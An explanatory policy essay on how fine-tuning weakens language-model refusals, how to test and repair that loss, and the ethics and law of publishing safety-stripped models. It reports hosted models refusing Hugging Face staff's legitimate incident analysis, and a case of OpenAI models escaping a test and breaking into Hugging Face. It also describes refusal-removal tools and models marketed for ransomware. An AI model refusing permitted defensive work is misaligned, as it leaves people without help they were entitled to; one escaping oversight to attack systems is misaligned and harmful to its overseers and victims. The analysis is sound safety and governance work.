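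A fine-tuned model's purpose is a poor predictor of whether it will help hackers. CyberXP Agent, which its makers trained on cybersecurity data, became better at resisting hacking requests, while Sushi-Coder became worse. These results don't measure how capable either model is at hacking.

### Why people should check the grader

Reading thousands of answers by hand is slow, so testers usually have another AI model decide whether each one is harmful. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that this method has a serious weakness, because the grader can count a loss of usefulness as a loss of safety. They had trained some models to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter, and the models then responded to harmful requests in much the same way. The grader labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe.

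Such mistakes could change the booking company's result. Suppose people read the 36 answers from the new version that the grader marked as harmful and find that eight are gibberish. The new version's rate of harmful answers falls from 9 to 7 per cent, while the original's stays at 4. The difference is now 3 points, with an interval from about −0.2 to 6.2, so the company can no longer be confident that the rate has changed.

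People should also read a random sample of the answers that the grader marked as safe, or they will miss any unsafe answers among them. It helps if they don't know which model wrote each answer.

Using several AI graders is sensible, but people are still needed. Han and Takahashi used three AI models to grade the answers, and all three agreed on only about 22 per cent of them. In some cases, relying on one grader instead of the majority would have reversed the conclusion about whether a repair had made a model safer.

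### Repairing lost refusals

If the loss is real, the company can try to repair it. Researchers have proposed more than thirty methods, which Seth and colleagues sort into four groups.

| Repair | What it requires | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust the weights after fine-tuning | The new version and earlier versions of the model for reference | A repaired file, within seconds |
| Repeat the fine-tuning in a way that protects refusals | The original model and the training data | A new file, after hours of training |
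| Train the model to stop giving harmful answers | Examples of what it should forget and what it should keep | A new file, after further training |
| Adjust the model's internal calculations while it runs | The model and adjustments prepared in advance | No new file |

The last kind of repair can protect users of the company's own service, but not people who download only the weights. Only someone who still has the training data can repeat the fine-tuning, so a person who finds a damaged model online will probably need another method.

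Some repairs have worked well in tests. *NeST* (2026) reports that attacks on ten fine-tuned models succeeded 53.8 per cent of the time, compared with 44.5 per cent for the original models. Repair reduced this to 0.8 per cent. The method in *SafeGene* (2026) reduced average attack success from 39.9 to 28.4 per cent, slightly below its level before fine-tuning, without making the models less accurate at their new tasks.

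Han and Takahashi tried a small adjustment that someone can calculate once from an original model and then apply to many of its fine-tuned versions. On the small Llama models, it improved resistance to harmful requests by 8.5 points on average, more than fine-tuning had reduced it, but it helped some versions much more than others. On fine-tuned versions of a larger Qwen model, it also reduced acceptance of harmless requests by 7.6 points.

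These figures are hard to compare because researchers usually test a repair on their own damaged models with their own graders. The company therefore has to repeat its tests on the repaired model, including those with harmless requests and booking tasks.

Suppose the repaired version answers 18 of the same 400 harmful requests, or 4.5 per cent. That is half a percentage point more than the original model, with an interval from about −2.3 to 3.3 points. The repair seems to have worked, though the repaired version could still be about three points worse than the original. If the company used these requests while choosing a repair, it should confirm the result with new ones, because the chosen method may just happen to suit the old set.

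### What the model card should contain

The model card for a fine-tuned version should name the exact original model and describe the new training data. It should also give the test results for both versions, with the number of requests, the languages, the instructions and the grading method. If the company repaired the model, the card should include results from before and after the repair. It should also list what the company did not test, so that someone considering the booking model for a clinic knows it has not been tested on medical questions.

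Few model cards describe safety testing in detail. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face and found safety-related information for 75.2 per cent. Much of it consisted of general warnings, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", with no account of how the developer had tested it. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that about 65 per cent of a sample of 100 cards mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially.

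Among these 500 models, Chae and colleagues found no meaningful link between a model's popularity and how thoroughly its card covered such matters. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) studied 97,940 models of all kinds with more than 100 downloads and found information about limitations and responsible use scarce or missing. Some of the text is also copied from card to card. *RiskRAG* (2025) reports that about 64,000 of the 450,000 cards on Hugging Face in July 2024 had a section on risks, but only 2,672 of those sections were unique.

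None of these counts shows how many fine-tuned models come with before-and-after safety results. Han and Takahashi came closest. They used software to search the cards of 2,688 versions of small models and found some mention of safety in 147, or 5.5 per cent. For versions of the larger Llama-3.1-8B, they found it in 324 out of 3,353, or 9.7 per cent. They counted even statements that the maker had removed the refusals, so the share with test results is probably much lower. They also found that the safety notes were a poor guide to how the models performed.

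### Deciding who should get the model

Before it sees the results, the company should decide how large a loss it would accept, since afterwards it will be tempted to accept whatever it finds. It can then publish the weights, offer them only to people it approves, or keep the model to itself.

It makes sense for a company to publish the weights if the model has no new dangerous skill, any loss of refusals is within the limit, and other people would benefit. If the results are uncertain, or the model is useful mainly to specialists, the company can restrict access while it does more tests. But anyone it approves could pass on a copy, so it shouldn't give even a few people weights that would be dangerous in public. If it can't repair a serious loss of refusals, or the model has gained a skill that would help an attacker, the company should keep the weights private. It may still be able to use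 the model on its own servers with filters and monitoring.

The booking company probably has little reason to publish its model, which is useful mainly to its own staff and guests. A model trained on customers' messages may also reveal personal information from them. A university group that has adapted a model to read old court records has more reason to publish, because other historians could use it. Whoever publishes may also take on legal duties for the modified model.

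Before-and-after tests can detect an accidental loss of refusals, but they can't show what a later user could remove. Someone who downloads the booking model can train away all its refusals, including those the company restored. If the company added no dangerous skill, the resulting model should be about as dangerous as the original would be without refusals. The company can then rely on the original developer's worst-case tests, if the developer ran any and published the results.

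## Whether it is wrong to make or publish a safety-stripped model

The hotel-booking company weakened its model's refusals by accident and wants to restore them. Other people remove refusals on purpose, and some publish the resulting models for anyone to download. Many of them believe they are defending a freedom, while their critics think this helps criminals. The two sides often misunderstand each other because they treat several different acts as one.

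### Four separate acts

Suppose a university researcher trains the refusals out of an open-weight model on a secure computer to find out how much information about pathogens the model can provide. She could then publish nothing, or publish her finding, for example that the altered model answered 95 per cent of dangerous questions. She could also publish her method, so that other people can repeat the work, or upload the altered weights.

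| Act | What it adds to knowledge | What it adds to danger |
|---|---|---|
| Removing safety training in private | Shows what an attacker could get from the model | Little, unless somebody steals or leaks the weights |
| Publishing the finding | Warns developers, governments and likely victims | Little if the weakness is already well known, though it may inspire imitators |
| Publishing the method | Lets other researchers check the result and design defences | Lets other people repeat the work, including on later and stronger models |
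| Publishing the weights | Lets other people test the altered model directly | Gives the model to people who could not have made it, and nobody can take it back |

The private experiment is hard to object to if she guards the weights, since a worst-case test of an open-weight model requires something like it. Publishing the finding is also easy to defend. Anyone who follows the subject already knows that refusals are easy to remove, so an attacker learns little from one more confirmation. A result about a particular model can still help its developer or a government.

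Uploading the weights is often the most dangerous of the four acts, because someone with no special skill can use them the same day. But published weights never improve, so a model that looks alarming today may look weak in two years, whereas a method for removing safety training can keep working on each new model. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed a program that removes refusals automatically, said that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release, according to the Financial Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*.

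Anyone who can follow simple instructions can use a finished program for removing safety training, whereas a paragraph about the general idea helps only specialists. Publishing such a program may help unskilled criminals as much as uploading a stripped model's weights.

### The case for uncensored models

In *Uncensored Models* (2023), Eric Hartford, who makes and publishes models without refusals, gave four reasons for making them. He calls refusals "unarguably a good thing" for popular public services and agrees that spreading bomb-making instructions is not a worthy goal, but he objects to having no alternative to models that refuse.

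One of his reasons is ownership. His toaster toasts when he wants and his knife cuts what he wants, so he thinks a model on his own computer should answer when he asks it something. This is a strong argument about a model that its owner keeps. It is much weaker as a defence of publishing the model, because other people can then run it on their own computers and use it against others.

Another reason is cultural diversity. Many open models of the time had been trained on ChatGPT's answers, and Hartford thought they had picked up American popular culture and a progressive political bias along with its refusals. He wanted Christians, Muslims, Democrats and Republicans to have models of their own. The argument is convincing for refusals about politics, religion or sex, and the censored answers of DeepSeek's R1 are a good example of what he feared. But a community that wants a model to share its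 view of marriage can still want it to refuse to write phishing messages.

Hartford also points to legitimate uses that refusals block. A novel may contain murder and torture, adults may enjoy erotic role-play, and a person can be curious about how a bomb works without wanting to build one. He is right about all three, but a model without refusals will explain bombs just as readily to someone who does want to build one.

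Hartford's last reason is that people who want to add their own rules to a model need to start from one that follows instructions but has no rules yet. They could keep that intermediate version private and publish only the finished model. But a small group may not be able to afford to make the intermediate version, and an upload like Hartford's spares them the expense.

Hartford later asked GPT-4 to reply to his essay and published the reply as *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*. He thought both sides had some validity but called his own argument "stronger and, of course, correct".

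Weidmann objects to safety training on more political grounds, calling it "censorship" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). He complained to NPR that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable, and that this creates a stifling intellectual climate. He also fears that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently.

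"Censorship" describes some refusals better than others. A model that won't discuss Xi Jinping because a government forbids it is clearly censored, but a model that won't help someone write ransomware hasn't stopped anyone from reading, speaking or publishing. Calling refusals censorship becomes more reasonable as more people rely on a few companies' models to look things up, because those companies' rules then affect what a whole society can easily learn. This is a good reason to want more open debate about what models refuse, but not to remove every refusal at once.

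The argument about power has some force, since AI companies keep helpful-only versions of their best models for themselves. But a stripped open-weight model is still less capable than the leading closed models, and powerful people can download it too. Those most exposed to its misuse include pensioners and small businesses, who already have little power.

Weidmann says that most of the demand for such models comes from legitimate research (何, 2026, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*). Nobody can check this, because people run the models in private. The moral problem would remain even if most users are harmless, as they may well be, because a few fraudsters can reach many victims.

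### The defender whose requests were blocked

In July 2026 an AI system broke into the hosting company Hugging Face and took more than 17,000 recorded actions. The company's staff wanted to use AI models to work out from the log what had happened and which credentials the attacker had touched. They first tried leading hosted models, but the log was full of real attack commands and harmful code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff then ran Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own machines and did in hours what would usually take days, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

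Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the models that refused were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The attack came from OpenAI models that had escaped from a test. The attacker was therefore unrestricted, while the defender's own tools refused to do the work.

This case is the best practical evidence for critics of refusals, because the refusals protected nobody and delayed work that might have protected people. A moral argument based only on the harm that refusals prevent leaves out cases like this one.

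But Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, and its account doesn't mention anyone removing the model's safety training. The incident supports having a capable open-weight model ready and making hosted services better at recognising defenders, but it doesn't show that anyone needs to publish stripped models. If GLM-5.2 had refused too, the staff would have had a good reason to remove its refusals, and they could have done so without uploading the result. Hugging Face wrote that the incident was no argument against safety measures on hosted models, and it advised other defenders to choose and check a model before they need one.

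### The case against publishing

Critics of publication argue that the publisher can foresee that somebody will use the model to hurt others, and that uploading it contributes to that harm. In their view, the publisher is partly responsible even though another person chooses to commit the crime. They also argue that most of the benefits are available in narrower ways, so the publisher has no good enough reason to put strangers at risk.

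Anyone who uploads a capable stripped model in 2026 can foresee that a criminal might download it. Lin and colleagues cite earlier research that found cybercriminals increasingly running malicious services on uncensored models. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that such a model is "a natural magnet for the bad guys". Not knowing who the victim will be doesn't excuse the publisher, just as it doesn't excuse a driver who speeds past a school.

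Whether it is wrong to publish a stripped model depends on how likely and how serious the harm is, and what good comes of taking the risk, not just on whether the harm is foreseeable. A shop that sells thousands of kitchen knives can foresee that one will be used in a stabbing, but we don't think the shop should close. Confirmed victims of stripped language models are hard to find, which weakens the critics' case against a model that adds little to what criminals already have. It is a much weaker excuse for publishing a model that could help with a mass-casualty weapon, because nobody should wait for an epidemic to find out whether the model is dangerous.

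It is less obvious that the publisher contributes to a fraud by a stranger. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), the philosophers Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree that depends on how bad the main wrong is, what the helper knew, how much the help contributed, and how far the helper shared the wrongdoer's purpose. By these measures, someone who uploads a general-purpose stripped model is far less complicit than a getaway driver, who knows the plan and wants it to succeed. But the publisher may help with many crimes rather than one, and cannot withdraw that help as the driver can by changing his mind and driving off.

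Publishers often reply that criminals would have used another model. Where that is true, the upload does less harm, and anyone who judges acts only by their consequences has less reason to object. Other people think that taking part in a wrong matters in itself. A getaway driver, for example, can't excuse himself because the gang had a second driver waiting. Counting downloads won't resolve this disagreement, which matters only for models that criminals could easily replace.

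Hartford ends his essay by telling readers that they are responsible for what they do with a model's output, just as they are with a knife, a car or a lighter. He has some support from legal philosophy. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued in *Causation in the Law* (1959) that when a person freely and deliberately exploits a situation to do harm, we usually regard that person, rather than whoever created the situation, as the cause of the harm. They also recognised that people can be liable for giving others the opportunity to do harm.

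The fact that misuse is deliberate can't excuse the person who removed a model's refusals, because refusals are there to hinder deliberate misuse. Similarly, suppose a pharmacist leaves the drug cabinet unlocked overnight, and a thief takes a drug and poisons someone. The thief deserves far more blame, but we would still blame the pharmacist, because the lock was there to keep thieves out.

Someone who downloads a model has made no promise to the public, whereas the pharmacist accepted a duty to lock the cabinet. That difference probably makes the hobbyist less blameworthy, but we owe some care even to people we have promised nothing. A man who finds a box of fireworks on his own land shouldn't leave it open beside a playground, even though he never agreed to look after the children there.

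The claim about narrower alternatives is the easiest to dispute. A novelist could use a model retrained only to write dark fiction, and a researcher could share weights with a few colleagues who have good reason to study them. But a convincing threat in a novel reads much like a real one, so the novelist's model may still refuse to write it, and restricted sharing tends to favour researchers with well-known employers. These drawbacks seem small beside a risk to strangers when the purpose is entertainment. If a security researcher has no other way to get a suitable model, though, they may be large enough to change whether making or publishing one is wrong.

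Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the potential benefits of models without safeguards don't outweigh the risks. She also stresses, 何 reports, that publishers lose control of a model once they release it. Whether the benefits outweigh the risks depends on the model, since a stripped model that can barely write a paragraph poses no danger. But publishers lose control of any model they release, so they should be more confident in their decision than someone who could correct a mistake later.

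### A novelist's private model

Suppose a novelist removes the refusals from a model on her laptop so that it will help her write a kidnapping scene. She is the only user and does not intend to commit the crime. A thief who took the laptop would probably wipe and sell it. Hartford's argument from ownership therefore applies in full, and the argument against publishing is hardly relevant to her.

She might instead download a stripped model that someone else published. Her download adds one to the model's download count and may slightly encourage the publisher, but it would be unreasonable to hold her responsible for a stranger's fraud.

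The answer changes if she uploads her version for other writers to enjoy. Even if she describes it as a writing aid and most people who download it are writers, a fraudster can still use it. She could instead share her revised fiction-writing instructions for an ordinary model, or retrain the model more narrowly and check which refusals remain. If neither works, she has to decide whether other writers' convenience is worth the risk, and for a highly capable model it probably isn't.

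### A model advertised for attacks

In November 2026, Stokel-Walker found models on Hugging Face that their makers marketed for offensive cybersecurity. The makers of one version of GLM-5.3 said that in their tests it had produced working ransomware and keyloggers (programs that secretly record what a person types).

"Offensive security" is also a lawful profession. Companies pay specialists to break into their networks and report the weaknesses, and those specialists may need attack programs, so the description doesn't prove that the makers want anyone to commit a crime. But a lawful tester has the network owner's permission, and anyone can download a public model without showing that they have it.

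The advertisement affects how we judge the makers because it is evidence of what they intended and expected. Someone who uploads a general model can say that crime was an unwelcome side effect, but that defence sounds much less plausible from someone who lists ransomware among the model's successes.

How a stripped model is marketed matters less for the victims. In October, Hugging Face removed a stripped version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had openly marketed for attacks, but the same account still offered another under a plainer name. The maker said this second version refused only 7.5 per cent of harmful requests. If the two versions were similar, the plainer name made the second one look more respectable without making it safer.

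### GPT-4chan

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a YouTube channel, trained the open model GPT-J on more than three years of posts from a 4chan message board notorious for racist and hateful content. He let the resulting model, GPT-4chan, write more than 30,000 posts there without telling readers they came from a bot, and he also published the weights. GPT-4chan was not safety-stripped in the strict sense, because GPT-J was a base model with no safety training to remove, but it raises the same moral questions.

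Stanford computer scientist Percy Liang and political scientist Rob Reich wrote a statement condemning what Kilcher had done. More than 300 people signed it, including researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI and DeepMind, according to AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber’s language model prank*. Liang and Reich accepted that training a model on toxic speech can be reasonable, for example to help detect it, but they objected to how Kilcher used his model. He had described that use as a prank and light-hearted trolling.

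The posts are easy to criticize because Kilcher deceived people who had not agreed to take part in an experiment and added thousands of hateful messages to a forum that people read. He could have studied the model's output without posting any of it.

It is harder to judge whether publishing the weights was wrong. Vee (2022) explains in *Automated Trolling* that anyone with a little technical knowledge could download the model and produce more of the same language. On the other hand, researchers who study online hate could learn something from it, and people on 4chan already wrote plenty of such posts unaided. Fortune (2022) reported that Hugging Face ended access after more than 1,000 downloads. Clément Delangue, its chief executive, said the company had also rushed out a first version of a system for restricting access to a model. Restricting access from the beginning would have let researchers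 study the model without making it available to every troll.

Kilcher repeatedly asked his critics for a concrete instance of harm. That is reasonable to ask of people who say harm has occurred, but it isn't a complete defence, because an act can endanger people without harming them, as when a drunk driver gets home safely. How much danger the weights created is debatable, but for a 2022 model it was probably modest.

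Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* also criticised the reaction, describing a letter condemning a single independent researcher as "unnecessary pitchfork behaviour". Hundreds of signatures against one man look excessive beside the mild response to companies that have published far more capable models with little testing. Consistent critics would hold those companies to at least the same standard.

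### How much of a dangerous result to publish

Biologists faced a similar choice in 2011, after two teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread between ferrets through the air. A US advisory board recommended that the teams publish their conclusions but leave out the details someone would need to repeat the work. Other scientists replied that health agencies needed those details to recognise dangerous mutations in wild birds. Nobody had a working system for sharing the details only with vetted scientists. The board supported publication after it saw revised papers in 2012, and the teams published their methods. Advising AI researchers to share their work only with people who need it is likewise useless unless somebody has set up a way to do that.

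In 2023 a few researchers retrained Meta's Llama 2 until it refused fewer than 1 per cent of the harmful requests in two tests. They wanted Meta to reconsider its policy of publishing powerful models. They did not share the altered weights outside the group, and withheld the training data and exact method. They thought the basic idea, the cost and the results were enough to convince people. They admitted that their work might inspire imitators, but considered the risk of direct misuse low because other people had already published uncensored versions of Llama 2 and their own weights were secure.

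Some readers thought that even this went too far. One had confirmed the same weakness in other work but published nothing because they had no solution. A member of another team planned to share similar results privately with politicians. Private warnings make sense for a weakness that nobody else is likely to find. In this case, another group had independently found much the same thing, so silence would have protected few people and left the public trusting refusals that didn't work.

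OpenAI also withheld the retrained weights when it tested gpt-oss in 2025, and described the training only in general terms. It had a stronger reason than the Llama 2 group, because its staff had tried to make the model as good as possible at dangerous biology. But OpenAI's results also supported its own decision to publish gpt-oss, and outsiders could not check them by repeating the work. A company in this position should let independent testers see what it withholds from the public.

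Researchers can't always publish a finding and hold back the method. In 2024 Andrew Arditi and colleagues found that a small part of a model's internal machinery could determine whether it refused a request. The finding helps explain why safety training is so fragile, which anyone building sturdier safeguards has to understand, but it also gave other people a scientific basis for removing refusals. Arditi told Stokel-Walker, "I honestly feel a bit torn". According to 何, he would like a middle way between models that developers control completely and models that have lost almost every restriction, and wants research into customising models without removing all their safeguards.

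Arditi's mixed feelings make sense. If he and his colleagues had kept quiet, defenders would have known less about a weakness that someone else would probably have found. But researchers can publish such a discovery without turning it into a program that works for people who don't understand it. Programmers who write such programs can point to a tradition in computer security of sharing attack code. GitHub, a site where programmers share software, told the Financial Times that code of this kind has "educational value" and is a net benefit to the security community. The comparison is limited, because defenders can use published attack code to test a repair and then install it everywhere, but nobody can repair the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

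### What researchers are expected to do

Some of the norms for this research appear in formal documents, and others are habits that careful researchers share.

| Norm | Where to find it in writing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the purpose and the possible harms | The checklist for papers at NeurIPS, a large AI conference | Covers only papers that people submit there |
| Use the least dangerous model that answers the question | Mostly custom | Depends on the researcher's judgement |
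| Store altered weights securely | AI companies' safety policies and NIST's draft guidance on misuse | Aimed at large developers |
| Tell the developer before publishing | Standards for reporting software flaws, such as ISO/IEC 29147 | The developer can't repair copies that people already have |
| Withhold high-risk weights or control access to them | The NeurIPS checklist | Leaves much to the researcher's judgement |
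| Get an ethics review | Rules on research with people, and the Menlo Report (2012) on computing research | Review boards look mainly at risks to participants |

A researcher who wants to know whether a new defence survives retraining can often find out with a small model and harmless text, as in the experiments that used ordinary medical text in place of dangerous biology. A stronger model is justified if the question is about strong models, as it was when OpenAI tested gpt-oss. The researcher should delete the altered weights when they are no longer needed, because even well-guarded weights are a risk while they exist.

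Notifying a developer that its model's safety training can be removed is different from reporting an ordinary software flaw. The AI security company Alice didn't notify Meta, Google or GitHub before it shared its findings on stripped models with the Financial Times. Google responded that the removal technique was a known challenge for all open models, so it would have learned little about the technique from advance notice. Notice is more useful when a researcher discovers a new weakness, or finds that a particular model contains unexpectedly dangerous knowledge. The developer can then change its next model, or hold back one it was about to publish.

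US federal rules tell boards that review research on human subjects not to consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. A board could therefore carefully review how a study treats its volunteers without asking what would happen if the researchers released the model. NeurIPS partly fills this gap by letting its reviewers refer a paper for a separate ethics review. But papers often reach a conference after the work is finished, when the weights may already be online.

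These norms don't bind a hobbyist who has no university and submits no papers. Hobbyists can still follow them, and the reasons for them apply outside a research job too. Controlling access to the weights probably matters most for a hobbyist, because strangers can't misuse the model without access to it.

### Access for people with a good reason

A company can also give approved people a hosted model that refuses less. Anthropic restricts access to Claude Mythos 5 but offers the related Claude Fable to the public. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, points out that Fable is more likely to refuse to turn a software flaw into a working attack. A security team with access to Mythos can therefore do legitimate work that the public model might refuse.

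Neither model is safety-stripped, and Anthropic can end a customer's access to either because it keeps the weights. An approved customer could still abuse the model or let someone steal the customer's login details, so the host has to keep monitoring after granting access.

Fable was one of the models that refused Hugging Face's requests, and Mythos might have refused fewer. But a company in the middle of a break-in can't wait for approval to use it. It would also have to send its logs to an outside company, and Hugging Face's logs referred to stolen credentials. Defenders may benefit from having both an approved hosted model and an open-weight model on their own machines.

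Weidmann would probably see vetted access as proof of what he fears, since a large company decides who may use its less restricted model. He has a point, because a bank with a security department will find it easier to get approval than a small hospital or an independent researcher, and an AI company may be reluctant to approve someone who plans to criticise it. Companies could reduce the problem by letting an independent body judge researchers' applications, publishing the reasons for rejection and allowing appeals. They could also approve hospitals and other likely targets in advance, so that security staff already have access if an attack comes at night or on a weekend.

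## What laws, licences and hosting rules require

A hobbyist can ignore a conference's ethics checklist, but a government can prosecute them, a developer can accuse them of breaking a licence, and a hosting site can delete their upload. As of December 2026, most laws written for AI models apply to large developers. Someone who removes a language model's refusals and publishes it has few specific legal duties, though older criminal laws may apply if they made the model for use in attacks.

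### The EU's rules for model developers

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. This includes a company in Beijing that offers its model in the EU. According to guidelines from the European Commission (2025), which enforces these rules, a developer who uploads a model to a hosting site is the provider, and the site is not.

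Providers must document how they built and tested a model, inform businesses that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Those outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence does not have to supply the documentation or appoint a representative, but must still follow a copyright policy and publish the summary.

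To qualify for this exemption, the provider has to publish the weights and let anyone use, change and share the model without paying. Research-only licences don't qualify, and neither do licences like Meta's for Llama, which requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. A provider can still verify who its users are and forbid uses that seriously endanger the public without losing the exemption, as long as the restrictions are proportionate and don't discriminate.

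The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the dangers of models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. The Commission can also designate a model because of its abilities, so a dangerous model trained with less computing can still be covered. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must test the model against attack, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft, whether the weights are open or closed.

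A provider can contest this classification by showing that its model is less capable than the computing power used to train it suggests, but not by pointing to its safeguards. The Commission considers that a highly capable model poses systemic risk however well its provider protects it. EU law therefore doesn't count refusals when classifying a model, much like OpenAI's tiers.

### Testing under the Code of Practice

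The Act doesn't specify which tests to run. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025, gives more detail. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to bring out a model's abilities with techniques such as fine-tuning, and to match what realistic attackers could do. They also agree to make their safeguards robust enough for the way they release the model, and the Code gives fine-tuning attacks as an example of what those safeguards may face.

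This is a strong reason to run a malicious fine-tuning test on an open-weight model. But the Code sets no pass mark, and each company defines how much risk it will accept. A company that doesn't sign, as Meta chose not to in 2025, must still obey the Act and explain how it complies by other means. The Commission has warned that such companies may receive more requests for information.

The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained its powers to enforce them a year later. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. This extension covers DeepSeek's R1 but not gpt-oss, which was released three days after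 the cut-off.

The first test of these powers concerns safety incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning both companies. Those inquiries may reveal little about how the Commission will treat open weights. Its power to restrict access to them is also weaker, because an order can't reach copies that people have already downloaded.

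### When changing a model makes someone its provider

Under the Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. A common estimate of that computing is:

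> Training computing in FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens processed

Fine-tuning usually leaves the number of weights unchanged, so the test mostly compares how much text the model processed in its original training and in fine-tuning. Suppose a developer trained a model with 200 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, and someone then retrains it on 300 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues used about that much text when they tried to teach models the biology that had been filtered out of their training data, a much more ambitious task than removing refusals.

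| | Tokens | Computing (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁵ |
| One third of the original | 5 trillion | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| Retraining | 300 million | 3.6 × 10²⁰ |

The retraining used 0.002 per cent of the original computing. It would have to be almost 17,000 times larger to reach the threshold.

If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the Commission substitutes a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. The retraining in the example would still fall short by a factor of about 9,000. Retraining a model with eight billion weights on the same amount of text would fall short of the lower threshold by a factor of about 2,300. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the guidelines don't specify whether successive changes add up. This hardly matters for removing refusals,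 since someone would have to repeat the retraining thousands of times to reach the threshold.

The Commission chose a high threshold so that most people who adapt models would not take on a provider's duties. It also reasoned that the original developer can't foresee how a very large modification will change the risk. Removing refusals, by contrast, takes little computing and any developer of an open-weight model can foresee it, which is a good reason to expect the original developer to cover it in its own risk assessment.

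A regulator could argue that removing refusals from a highly capable model significantly changes its systemic risk, however little computing it takes. The guidelines allow for this argument because they call the compute test only indicative. The Commission's FAQ is narrower, saying that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they exceed the one-third compute threshold. Neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. Until it does, someone who has only removed refusals is unlikely to have a provider's duties.

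A hobbyist may have another defence, since the Act covers models that people supply "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not they charge. A company that gives away a stripped model to attract customers would find that defence harder to use. If the Commission treated a modifier as a provider, the modifier would have to document only the modification. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the modifier would also have to notify the Commission and assess and reduce that risk.

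The hotel-booking company that fine-tunes a model on customers' messages is therefore very unlikely to become the model's provider. But it still has to follow data protection law when it uses those messages, however little computing the training takes.

### Other laws that can reach the modifier

Laws against hacking tools may matter more than AI laws to someone who publishes a model with its safety training removed. The 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime requires its members to outlaw distributing programs designed or adapted primarily for offences such as breaking into computers, if the distributor intends them to be used for such offences. It exempts authorised security testing. Britain's Computer Misuse Act goes further, covering anyone who supplies a program or data believing that it is likely to be used for such an offence.

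A general model without refusals would be hard to fit under the treaty's definition, because it has many lawful uses. A model trained for computer break-ins and advertised by its maker with examples of working ransomware fits much better. Prosecutors would still have to prove what the maker intended or believed, and a warning to use the model only with permission might help the defence.

Victims may also be able to sue. A new EU product liability directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control can be liable as if they had made it. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it would rarely help someone injured through a hobbyist's model. Victims would also have to show that a defect in the model caused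 their injury, which is hard if they never learn which model the attacker used.

### Tools for making sexual abuse material

Lawmakers have been most willing to ban a tool itself when it produces sexual images of children or of people who haven't consented. The EU's ban on such AI systems applies from December 2, 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Breaking it can cost a company up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

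The ban covers systems that providers intend for this purpose, as well as systems where such images are a foreseeable and repeatable result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which reproduces lawmakers' reasons for the ban, lists "refusal training" among the possible safeguards. The safeguards must withstand foreseeable attempts to bypass them "without significant technical modification". Lawmakers also wanted regulators to consider how a provider releases a system, including open-source release, when deciding what the provider should do about reported misuse.

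Who is responsible could depend on whether retraining an image model counts as a "significant technical modification". If it does, the original provider may have done enough by blocking ordinary misuse, and responsibility would move to whoever removed the safeguards and offered the altered system. Otherwise, the provider would need safeguards that survive retraining, which researchers don't yet know how to build reliably. It seems more natural to treat retraining as significant, but the case for doing so is weaker because an amateur can remove the safeguards in an afternoon.

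The ban on intimate material covers realistic images, video, audio and similar content, so a text-only language model stripped of its safety training will usually fall outside it. The Act's ban on using systems that produce such material also does not apply to people acting in a purely personal capacity, but they can still face prosecution under national laws against making or possessing abuse material.

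Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply an image generator "made or adapted" for creating child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The definition covers information in electronic form, so it can include a file of model weights. A later amendment allows authorised organisations to test whether models can produce such images, because a developer who tried this without permission could be committing a crime.

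### California, New York and Washington

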